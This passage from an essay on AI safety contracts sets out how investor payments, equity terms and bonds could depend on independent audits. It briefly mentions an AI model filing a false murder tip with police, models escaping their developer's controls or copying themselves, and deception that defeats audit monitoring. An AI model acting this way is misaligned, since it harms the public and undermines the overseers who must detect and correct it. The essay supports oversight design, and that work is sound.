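3. **Stage One** is internal use for at least 30 days. **Stage Two** is use by up to 10,000 vetted outside users for at least 60 days, and the Auditor chooses a tenth of them. **Stage Three** is general release.
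4. The Company may start a stage only after the Auditor certifies that it has completed the audit in Schedule A, that the Model has passed the tests listed there, counting every attempt, and that the Company has dealt with every serious fault. If the Auditor can't reach a conclusion, the Model stays where it is.
5. **An Update** is any change to the Model's training, instructions, tools or safeguards. The Company must notify the Auditor first, and the Auditor has five working days to decide whether the Update needs a new audit. The Company may install an urgent security fix immediately and report it within 24 hours.
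6. **A Reportable Incident** is an event in which the Model contributes substantially to a death, a serious injury or more than $10 million of damage, enters a computer system without the owner's permission, or escapes the Company's controls. Theft of the Model also counts. This definition applies from the first time the Company runs the Model, including during tests.
7. The Company must report an incident to the Auditor within 72 hours after any employee has good reason to suspect it. The current stage then stops until the Auditor certifies that the Company has dealt with the cause. An incident that the Company reports on time does not reduce the payment.
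8. An independent trustee pays investors $20 million after Stage One, $30 million after Stage Two and $50 million after 12 months of Stage Three. There is no deadline. If the Company abandons the Model, the unpaid amount applies to its next one.
9. If the Company hides an incident or starts a stage without a certificate, investors lose every unpaid amount. The trustee gives the money to the recipient in Schedule B, which owns no shares in the Company.
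10. If a test in Schedule A changes or disappears, the Auditor chooses a replacement that is at least as demanding.

The parties would probably argue most about updates. An AI company may adjust its safeguards every week, and a full audit each time would discourage it from improving them. Letting the auditor decide which updates need a full audit avoids this but gives the auditor a lot of power over the company's schedule. Without the rule on abandoned models, a company that dropped a dangerous model would cost its investors the whole payment.

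The incident definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face but miss some stranger cases. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website, which injured nobody and required no break-in. The drafter could include every unauthorized action on an outside website, but the auditor would then receive many trivial reports. Philadelphia's police also complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the tip. A 72-hour limit that starts when an employee becomes suspicious won't prevent such delays if nobody is monitoring for incidents.

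### Paying for disclosure

Penalizing investors for safety incidents can encourage the company to hide them. Suppose investors lose $50 million if the company reports an incident, and the same amount if it hides the incident and outsiders discover it. If outsiders discover 40% of hidden incidents, hiding one costs investors only $20 million on average. Reporting costs them less only if the penalty for a hidden incident is more than 2.5 times the penalty for a reported one, or more than ten times if outsiders discover only 10%. Under the sample clause, investors therefore lose nothing for a reported incident and all the money not yet paid to them for a hidden one.

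Companies can also avoid bad news by not looking for it. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, finding that a model had reached a higher danger threshold would have required very costly protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued this gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

The law offers some protection against concealment, but it is slow. J&J's negotiators learned of the FDA investigation ten days before their chief executive assured Auris that the milestone was nearly certain. Auris's former shareholders won their claim over that assurance on appeal seven years later, and only because Auris had not agreed to disregard statements made outside the contract. Investors in a safety contract should have the company list every known incident in the contract itself.

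The usual answer to the concealment problem is to pay separately for disclosure. The contract could tie up to $10 million to how well the reporting system works, rather than pay a fee for each report, which would earn a company more if it had more incidents. Over a year, the auditor would stage 20 fake incidents without warning the staff responsible for catching them. If the staff reported 18 of them, each within 72 hours, the company would earn $9 million, however many real incidents it had.

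This should improve the reporting of ordinary incidents. It probably wouldn't be enough for an incident that threatened to delay a major release, since the delay alone could cost the owners billions. For such incidents, the contract needs a source of information that the company's leaders don't control. Anthropic already lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation, but the reports go to people inside the company. A safety contract could give employees the same protections when they report an incident directly to the auditor.

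## Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the sample clause, investors receive nothing until the auditor certifies a release stage. If the company can choose a lenient auditor, wording the clause carefully won't help much.

### What the auditor examines

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, is probably the most detailed plan so far. They want auditors to examine the whole company instead of a single model. An auditor would look at its models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what it uses that hardware for, and how it makes safety decisions. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft or sabotage of models, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

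An accurate audit of one model can still mislead people about the company. The company may run many versions and show the auditor the best-behaved one. It may connect the audited model to a new tool a week later, or combine it with other software that makes a harmless model dangerous. It may protect its public product well but store its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on poorly defended computers. A thief could then run the model without any safeguards.

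The sample clause is open to this problem because it pays for the release of one model. The company could pass every stage while its staff used a more dangerous, unreleased model. The drafter can reduce this risk by having the auditor examine security and decision-making across the company, even if the contract's tests cover only one model.

How much an auditor can find depends on its access. At a minimum, it must be able to send the model many questions and read the answers. To learn how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed, it also needs a version without them. Deeper audits require the weights, training records, logs of computer use and interviews with staff. The company must not look at the auditor's test questions or train a model on them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

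### How confident the auditor can be

Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the upper levels depend on heavy investment in new auditing methods.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; questions to the model and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already in use |
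| 2 | Several months; partial access to the model's internals, logs and staff | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models and company activities | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
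| 4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Level 1 was about the best that anyone had achieved by the end of 2025. One of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Most evaluators at the time had only an ordinary user's access and tested a model once instead of following it as it changed. Brundage and his co-authors knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier AI company's safety culture. A level 1 audit can't establish that a model is safe or that the company has disclosed all its models. The auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. If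 a drafter asks for a certificate that the model "cannot" help with cyberattacks, the auditor will either refuse or claim more than the audit can show.

A safety milestone also makes a weak audit less trustworthy. At level 1 the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and even at level 2 it assumes that the company isn't deceiving it. That assumption is harder to defend when passing is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the audit needs a higher level of assurance than it would without a payment. Level 2 seems like a reasonable minimum, and level 3 would be better once somebody can provide it. The fee should not be an obstacle, since even $5 million a year is about 1.4% of the $367 million payment calculated earlier for an investor with a 10% stake.

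### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements they reported.

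Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. A control group of 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, selected at random, the researchers changed four things:

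- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

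The colleges also checked some of the control plants near the end of the second year to compare the two systems. Auditors in the control group had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, while auditors under the new system did so for about 5%.

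The difference can't be due to better auditors, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year, and those same firms reported more violations at the plants where they had been randomly assigned.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the treated plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, but the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the average reduction, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard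 deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

Duflo and colleagues could not determine which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when accuracy pay began, so accuracy pay probably helped on its own, but the researchers had not randomized its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the work. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient despite the checks.

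These results affect how large a safety payment must be. About 44% of the control group's readings were actually over the limit, so auditors passed roughly two-thirds of the violations. Under the new system they passed about one in seven. Suppose AI auditors passed careless releases at those two rates, and careful releases 90% of the time in both cases. The minimum payment for the investor with a 10% stake would be about $880 million with an auditor the company chose, but $290 million with one chosen and paid as in the experiment.

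AI auditors probably wouldn't match those rates exactly. A college can remeasure a chimney's smoke ten days later, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model could help build a weapon. Gujarat also had more than 30 audit firms, and its regulator could disconnect a plant's electricity. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work. A second team can repeat many AI tests, even if it can't settle every question of judgment.

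### Credit ratings

A company that sells bonds usually pays a rating agency to estimate how likely the company is to repay them. The agency has a reason to be generous, because the company can take its next bond elsewhere. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that found signs of this bias. Griffin and Tang examined ratings of collateralized debt obligations, investments backed by bundles of loans or bonds. At one agency, an internal monitoring team judged these investments more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

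These studies are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, but they suggest that the problem in Gujarat also occurs among large, well-known firms. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required companies to pay for ratings up front. This made it harder for a company to withhold payment over a disappointing rating, but the company still chose the agency.

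Having investors pay for the audit would not work for a safety milestone, because they receive money when the model passes and so have the same reason as the company to hire a lenient auditor. Bond investors, by contrast, want an accurate rating because they lose money if it is too generous. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would also want an accurate audit, but frontier AI companies already struggle to buy enough insurance. For now, the most practical payer is probably an independent trustee with money set aside at the start.

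### AI auditing in December 2026

On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which officials now list as SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports.

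The companies set dates at a meeting with officials on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying they will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026." The companies have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so some may hire auditors before there are definite standards to audit against. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An investor's contract that treated this commitment as a safety milestone would pay out once the company had signed an engagement letter, before anyone had examined a model.

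The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require an audit, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for an audit requirement in both states.

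The Illinois auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result. These rules would apparently still allow an investor's return to depend on the audit.

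But the Illinois audit would be a poor milestone on its own. The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the company writes itself. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as the control group in Gujarat did, so it could replace a strict one the following year. The audit provisions don't require rotation or repeat checks by a second team.

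Auditors are also scarce. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a few hundred people probably worked full time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI around the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specializes in tests for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year from the government. Private evaluators relied on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. These organizations may have grown since, but six large companies have now promised to hire auditors in the same month.

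Politics may shrink the pool of auditors further. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials have distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism. Its supporters try to calculate how to do the most good, and they generally favor slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience." A drafter should check that the company, the investors and any government whose approval they need will accept the proposed auditor.

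A dispute at OpenAI shows another difficulty. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

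Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. But an auditor depends on frank answers from staff, who will be cautious if they don't know what they may say. The contract should name the employees who can speak to the auditor without a manager present, list the information they can share, and treat retaliation as a breach.

### The panel that was to judge AGI

The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in October 2025 could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. If the panel verified the claim, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The research rights were due to expire in 2030 in any case.

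OpenAI could start the process but not decide the outcome, which was sensible because it had a strong financial reason to declare AGI early. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, what test they would apply or how long they could take. Any of these gaps could have led to a lawsuit with billions of dollars at stake.

In April 2026 the companies announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. The panel no longer decides when the payments end, and there is no sign that it ever ruled on a claim. Replacing an uncertain judgment with a date and a dollar limit made sense for sharing revenue, but it wouldn't work for a safety contract, because a model doesn't become safe just because time passes. A safety contract has to specify the judges, their procedure and their deadline before anyone knows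 what they will decide.

### Terms for the audit

The trustee who holds the investors' money can also appoint the auditor. At signing, the parties could agree on a list of perhaps five qualified organizations, and the trustee would draw one at random for each model. Neither the company nor the investors could dismiss the auditor except for proven misconduct. Because the draw is random, leniency would not improve an auditor's chance of getting the next job, but it might help the auditor get onto the list. A body with no stake in the deal, such as a government institute, should therefore compile the list if it is willing.

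The trustee should pay the auditor a flat fee that covers the work and doesn't depend on the result. For the $100 million contract in the sample clause, the parties might set aside $5 million for auditing. Part of it would pay a second team to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the tests, and auditors whose results the second team reproduced could earn a bonus. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor with a handful of possible clients may be unable to stay below that limit, so the contract should at least require it to disclose what share of its fees the client provides.

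Rotating auditors has limited value. Gujarat limited audit firms to three consecutive years at a plant, and false reports were still common. Frequent changes would also discard what an auditor had learned about a complicated company. One auditor could follow a model through all three release stages, with a new draw to choose the auditor for the next model. The contract should also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and impose a waiting period before anyone moves between the audit firm and the company. Recent company employees with rare skills could still help the auditor with a narrow technical task if the auditor disclosed their connection to the company.

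The auditor should publish its conclusion, the level of assurance, the areas it examined and any access the company refused. It can withhold its test questions and details that would help an attacker. The company should see a draft first so it can correct factual errors, and its objections should go on record. If the company's shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's now do, news of a failed audit could move the price, so the investors in the contract should learn the result at the same time as everyone else.

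An appeal can correct an auditor's mistake, but it can also give the company a second chance to get a bad model passed. Suppose an auditor passes 90% of careful releases and 30% of careless ones, and appeals overturn a third of all failures. The pass rates rise to about 93% and 53%, and the minimum payment for the investor with a 10% stake rises from $367 million to $550 million. To limit this, the company should be allowed to appeal only errors of fact or procedure. A second auditor from the list could decide within 30 days, while the model stays at its current stage. Appeals will correct errors only in the company's favor unless somebody can also challenge a mistaken pass, and the team that repeats the tests is well placed to do so.

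The contract also needs a rule for when no auditor is available. The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI requires outside evaluation but makes some allowance for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. In an investor's contract, a similar exemption would reward the company for not looking hard. It is safer to leave the money with the trustee and keep the model at its current stage until an auditor is free. Investors would keep their claim because the sample clause has no deadline. The delay could still cost the company far more than an audit, so when it signs the contract, it should pay a retainer to reserve an auditor's time.

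## Equity terms that depend on an audit

An auditor's certificate matters to investors only if something they own depends on it. Equity terms can make the audit result affect how many shares investors keep, what they pay for additional shares, or when they can sell. The choice of terms also determines who bears the loss after a failed audit. Under some terms, the company or its founders bear most of it and the investor loses little.

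### Funding in tranches

Suppose an investor agrees to buy $2 billion of new shares in the hypothetical $100 billion company, at today's price, once an auditor certifies its next model. If the company is worth $150 billion by then, the shares will be worth about $3 billion, so a failed audit would cost the investor about $1 billion in profit. If the company's value has dropped to $80 billion, the shares will be worth about $1.6 billion, so a failed audit would save the investor about $400 million. The investor therefore wants the model to pass only if the company's value has risen.

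The company goes without the $2 billion in both cases, though it could probably sell the shares to somebody else if its value had risen. Suppose the auditor finds weak safeguards that would take six months and $300 million to fix. The company has just lost a tranche and still has to pay for computing it ordered years ago, so it might skimp on the repair or release the model anyway to bring in revenue. Tsoy describes a similar tradeoff for regulators. Audits and fines increase spending on safety but reduce profits. Subsidies increase both, but the regulator has to fund them.

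One remedy is to reserve money for repairs. At signing, the investor would pay $300 million of the $2 billion to an outside trustee and receive shares for it. After a failed audit, the trustee would pay for repairs that a second auditor had approved, so the first auditor wouldn't have to assess its own advice. Once the company passed, it would receive whatever was left along with the rest of the tranche, so it would gain nothing by failing.

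The company shouldn't hold this reserve itself. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and many other American startups, lets directors abolish a special reserve they have set aside from money available for dividends (Delaware Code, *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* and the sections that follow it).

Delaware also allows partly paid shares, where the investor pays some of the price now and owes the rest. A contract could stop the directors from asking for the rest until the model passed the audit. If the company went bankrupt first, its creditors, including anyone who had won damages for an accident, could make the investor pay the balance for up to six years after the company issued the shares. This is a rare case in which shareholders can owe more than they have already paid, though a $2 billion balance would cover only 1% of $200 billion in damage.

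A repair reserve doesn't cover salaries or computing bills, so a company that depends on the tranche could still run short of cash. It is usually better to pay the company on schedule and make the number of shares the investor keeps depend on the audit.

### Preferred stock that an investor can lose

Suppose an investor owns 10% of the hypothetical company through $10 billion of preferred stock. If the company releases the model without the auditor's certificate, the investor loses 5% of that stock, or $500 million. An early release would earn the investor $220 million, so backing a release with no audit would leave it $280 million worse off.

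The investor might instead hope that a careless release would pass the audit. As before, the auditor passes 90% of careful releases and 30% of careless ones, so the investor needs at least $370 million at stake to prefer care. With $500 million at stake, a careful release costs the investor $50 million on average, because the auditor sometimes fails it by mistake. A careless release costs $350 million on average but earns $220 million, for a net loss of $130 million, which is $80 million worse than being careful.

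This works only if the investor gives up the stock soon after the release. At a discount rate of 15% a year, losing $500 million in three years is equivalent to losing $329 million today, and the careless release pays $23 million more. With a three-year wait, the loss must be at least $560 million, so the investor would have to forfeit about 6% of the stock, or the matter would have to be settled within a little over two years.

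These figures assume a penalty fixed in dollars. If the investor instead gives up a fixed number of shares and the share price rises by 15% a year, waiting doesn't weaken the penalty. But an accident would push the price down, shrinking the penalty when it should be largest. To prevent this, the contract could require the investor to give up 6% of the stock or shares worth $0.6 billion on the day of the transfer, whichever is more.

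The same penalty can be applied through the conversion rate. The preferred stock might convert into 100 million ordinary shares if the auditor certifies the release and 95 million if not. An extra dividend after a pass is less practical. A Delaware company can generally pay dividends only from its surplus, meaning net assets above its stated capital, or from profits of the current or previous year. A company with heavy losses might have neither, even if its model passed the audit. The dividend would also use cash the company needed.

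OpenAI accepted a harsher condition when it raised $6.6 billion in late 2024. The money would have become debt if the company had not changed its structure, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. A similar term tied to safety could turn an investor's shares into debt if the company released an uncertified model. Debt would be a poor penalty for this purpose, however. The investor would lose its share of future profits, but it would be repaid before shareholders if an accident bankrupted the company. The company would also have to repay the money, perhaps just when it needed cash for repairs.

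### Who should get the forfeited shares

If the company cancels the forfeited stock, every remaining share is a slightly larger part of the company. Suppose the company has 100 shares worth $1 billion each. The investor owns 10, a founder owns 20 and other people own 70. The investor forfeits half a share.

| What happens to the half share | Investor | Founder | Other holders | Outside foundation |
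|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company cancels it | −$0.45 billion | +$0.10 billion | +$0.35 billion | $0 |
| It passes to the foundation | −$0.50 billion | $0 | $0 | +$0.50 billion |

With cancellation, the founder gains $100 million from the failure, on top of any profit from releasing early. A founder who controls the release might skip the audit or give the auditor poor access. A lower conversion rate creates the same problem, because the other holders benefit from the shares the investor doesn't receive. The investor also loses slightly less than $0.5 billion, because its remaining shares become more valuable.

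If the shares pass to a foundation that is independent of the company, nobody who decides on the release benefits. The foundation shouldn't keep the shares, since it would then profit from the company's next launch. A trustee could sell them over several months and give the foundation the cash. The parties should avoid a foundation that the founders already support, because a founder might not mind if an investor's money went there.

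### Warrants that vest after a safe year

A warrant could let an investor buy shares once a model has been in general release for 12 months and the auditor has not withdrawn its certificate. Its value depends heavily on the purchase price. For a hypothetical company worth $100 billion, a right to buy $5 billion of new shares at today's price would be worth nothing if the company's value stayed the same, about $0.5 billion if it rose to $110 billion, and about $2.4 billion if it rose to $150 billion. The investor could therefore earn nothing or billions from the same safety result, and would care more about growth than about the audit.

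A purchase price close to zero, like the one cent in AMD's warrant for OpenAI, makes the reward steadier. Such a warrant for 0.5% of the company is worth about $0.5 billion at today's valuation. But existing shareholders pay for it, because the new shares dilute their stakes. A founder with 20% would lose about $100 million when the investor used the warrant, and so would again be better off if the model failed.

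The company can remove this conflict by always issuing the shares, to the investor after a safe year and to the foundation otherwise. The founder would lose $100 million either way, and the investor would still have about $0.5 billion at stake.

### Shares in escrow

In an escrow, an outside trustee holds property until somebody meets a condition. The investor with $10 billion of preferred stock could hand the trustee 6% of it at signing. The trustee would return the shares when the auditor certified the release, or pass them to the foundation if the company released the model without a certificate. The investor could keep its votes and dividends in the meantime.

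The investor would gain or lose the same amount as under the forfeiture terms, but it couldn't sell the shares first or refuse to give them up. The main weakness is again that the share price may collapse after an accident. The investor could deposit government bonds instead, though it would then earn a much lower return on that money.

A 2026 proposal would automate the release of escrowed money. An AI company would have to show that its computing records matched its safety claims by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal the underlying data. Each chip would have an identity number, and sensors would measure its electricity use to expose undeclared computers. Sealed hardware would also check the model against fixed rules, such as a ban on copying itself. Funding would stop within milliseconds of a violation.

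The proposal concerns philanthropic money for AI safety, not investors' returns. One respondent pointed out that donors mostly fund academics, nonprofits and small research teams, while frontier AI companies pay for their own safety work from revenue. Withholding donations would therefore have little effect on those companies.

An investor's contract could still use the idea to check narrow facts, such as whether a company had trained a model on undeclared computers. The technology is at an early stage, and a computing record can't establish that a model is safe. Cutting off payments instantly would also be dangerous with large sums, because one faulty sensor could freeze a $2 billion tranche. Pausing the payment until the auditor had investigated the alarm would be more sensible.

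### A profit cap that rises with each stage

OpenAI's old profit cap was the same for tested and untested models. A rising cap would let investors earn more as a model passed each stage of its release. For example, an investor that paid $10 billion for its shares could receive at most $12 billion before the first stage, $15 billion after the first, and $20 billion after the second, with no cap after the third. Any excess would go to the foundation, because if it went to the other shareholders, they would gain when a model failed a stage.

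If the shares are worth $30 billion, the investor gains $3 billion when the company passes the first stage, $5 billion at the second and $10 billion at the third. If they are worth $14 billion, the investor gains $2 billion at the first stage and nothing for now at the others. If they are still worth $10 billion, passing a stage has no immediate effect. The incentive is therefore strongest when the company has been very successful and may be absent when it is struggling, which could be when it is most tempted to rush.

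Weiss also warns that unusual structures may drive away the capital and talent that responsible AI development needs. Investors would probably accept a rising cap more readily than a fixed one, because it can eventually stop limiting their returns. A rising cap would be awkward for a publicly traded company, since investors who bought at different prices would have different caps.

### Limits on selling

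A contract can also stop investors from selling their shares until a model has built a safe record, for example over 12 months of general release. Investors keep all their shares but can't sell them while the price is high and any problems are still hidden.

Anthropic's public share sale shows that staged limits are practical. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists more than 20 dates on which existing shareholders can sell more of their stock, and some of these dates depend on when the company publishes its financial results. The co-founders can't sell most of their shares until Anthropic publishes its third-quarter 2027 results or until 365 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) reports that other employees and directors could sell up to 10% of their locked shares from the first day.

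None of these dates depends on safety. A drafter who adds a safety condition should also change "whichever comes first" to "whichever comes last". Otherwise the lock-up would end on a fixed date even if the model had failed its audit. The restriction should also cover business partners. Anthropic's lock-up doesn't cover the shares it placed with them, although securities law still restricts their resale.

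A limit on selling is too weak by itself to change the release decision. In the hypothetical company, an investor with a 10% stake who can't sell still gains $220 million on average from an early release. The limit only stops the investor from selling before the risk becomes apparent. It works better alongside a forfeiture, because the investor has to keep the shares until the auditor decides.

An audit condition may have more effect on founders who want cash. Mondaq's *When Everyone Wants In* reports that founders in the most competitive AI financings increasingly negotiate periods in which they can sell some of their shares. A contract could allow those sales only after the auditor certified a stage, so the condition would at least apply to people who can delay a release.

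### What goes in the charter

A company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document it files publicly with the state. Section 151(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets the rights of a class of shares depend on facts outside the charter, as long as the charter "clearly and expressly" sets out how those facts affect the shares. Under the Delaware Code, these facts include "a determination or action by any person or body," so an auditor's certificate should qualify. Delaware added this rule to Section 151 in 1983, and the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1, Title 8, Section 151, Delaware Code* (1994) defined "facts."

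Anthropic's charter already uses a condition of this kind to increase its trustees' power to elect directors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a version of the charter in which the last increase comes on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determines that the company has raised $6 billion, whichever is earlier. A safety condition would rely on the auditor's finding instead of the board's.

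The terms can also treat shareholders in the same class differently. At Bumble, a dating-app company, a share carries ten votes if the founder or the main outside investor owns it and one vote if anybody else does. A Delaware judge upheld this in *Colon v. Bumble, Inc.* (Laster, 2023) because the charter applied one formula to every share, even though the results differed. The same reasoning might allow a charter to take shares only from investors who had agreed to an uncertified release. But that case was about votes, and a court might be stricter about a rule that took away property.

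The charter can't leave the details to a private contract. At the software company N-able, several charter provisions were "subject to" an agreement between the company and its main investors. Laster (2024), in *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc*, ruled that this wording did not make the agreement part of the charter. Although a charter can depend on outside facts, its provisions must be written in the charter itself. Otherwise the parties to the agreement could change the charter without a shareholder vote, and the public might be unable to read the terms.

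A charter that required investors to forfeit shares "as the safety agreement provides" would therefore probably fail. But Jenkins (2024), in *What are “Facts Ascertainable” Outside of a Corporate Charter?*, reports a law firm's view that a charter may still refer to whether someone has breached a private agreement.

This affects how a drafter divides the terms. The charter is public, while the auditor has to keep its test questions secret.

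| Term | Where to put it |
|---|---|
| Conversion rate, dividend, profit cap or forfeiture for a class of shares | The charter, or a certificate that the board files under powers in the charter |
| Conditions for using a warrant | The charter or the board resolution that creates the warrant, with matching terms in the warrant agreement |
| Limits on selling, and automatic transfer to a foundation | The charter, the bylaws or a contract |
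| Tranches, repair money and instructions to the trustee | A contract |
| The auditor's tests, access and fee | A contract |
| An investor's veto over an uncertified release | The charter or a contract |

The automatic transfer relies on section 202 of the same law. According to FindLaw, this section allows terms that transfer an investor's shares to "any other person", which would include a foundation. Such terms bind existing shares only if their holders signed the agreement or voted for the restriction. Unless the company also states the restriction prominently on the share certificate or in the notice it sends to holders, the restriction binds only people who know about it. A forfeiture is therefore much easier to put into a new class of shares than to add later.

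The veto matters because a forfeiture can't affect a release that the investor has no power to delay. Laster notes that a 2024 amendment lets a Delaware company promise by contract not to take specified actions without someone's consent. The promise isn't enforceable if it conflicts with the charter, so the drafter should check for conflicts.

For the investor with $10 billion of preferred stock, the charter could include this clause: "If the Company releases a Model without the Auditor's certificate, 6% of each holder's Series S shares will transfer automatically to the Foundation." The charter would also have to define "Model" and "release," name the foundation, and specify who appoints the auditor and what the certificate must state. The auditor's contract would list the tests.

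## Loans and bonds priced by safety

Safety conditions can apply to a company's debt as well as its shares. Large companies often borrow by selling bonds. Either the interest on a bond (its coupon) or the repayment can depend on safety.

In the simplest design, the coupon rises if the company misses an audit. Sustainability-linked bonds already work this way, usually with environmental targets. In a second design, investors' money goes into an outside account and is used to compensate victims if the company's AI causes a defined kind of harm. The third is a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose principal if a defined disaster occurs. In the AI version, the company would also pay investors more when an independent index rated it less safe.

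A rising coupon pays investors more when the company misses a safety milestone, so only the company has a reason to meet it. In the other two designs, investors lose money after an accident, which should make them ask about safety before they buy.

### A bond that compensates victims

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes that an AI company choose a harmful event, define it in a bond's terms and sell the bond to investors. The investors' money would stay in escrow. If the event happened, some or all of the money would go to the victims. Otherwise investors would get it back with interest. Investors would fund this bond, whereas an oil driller posts its own money. The bond is closer to an insurance policy than to a loan because the company can't spend the money on chips.

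The proposal concerns "rogue" behavior by today's systems, meaning harm caused when a system departs from its stated objectives or safety policies. For example, a system might exploit a loophole in its instructions or keep stating falsehoods where accuracy matters. Papyshev and colleagues let the company define the exact trigger because they expect any fixed list to go out of date. An independent auditor would then rate both the system and the trigger.

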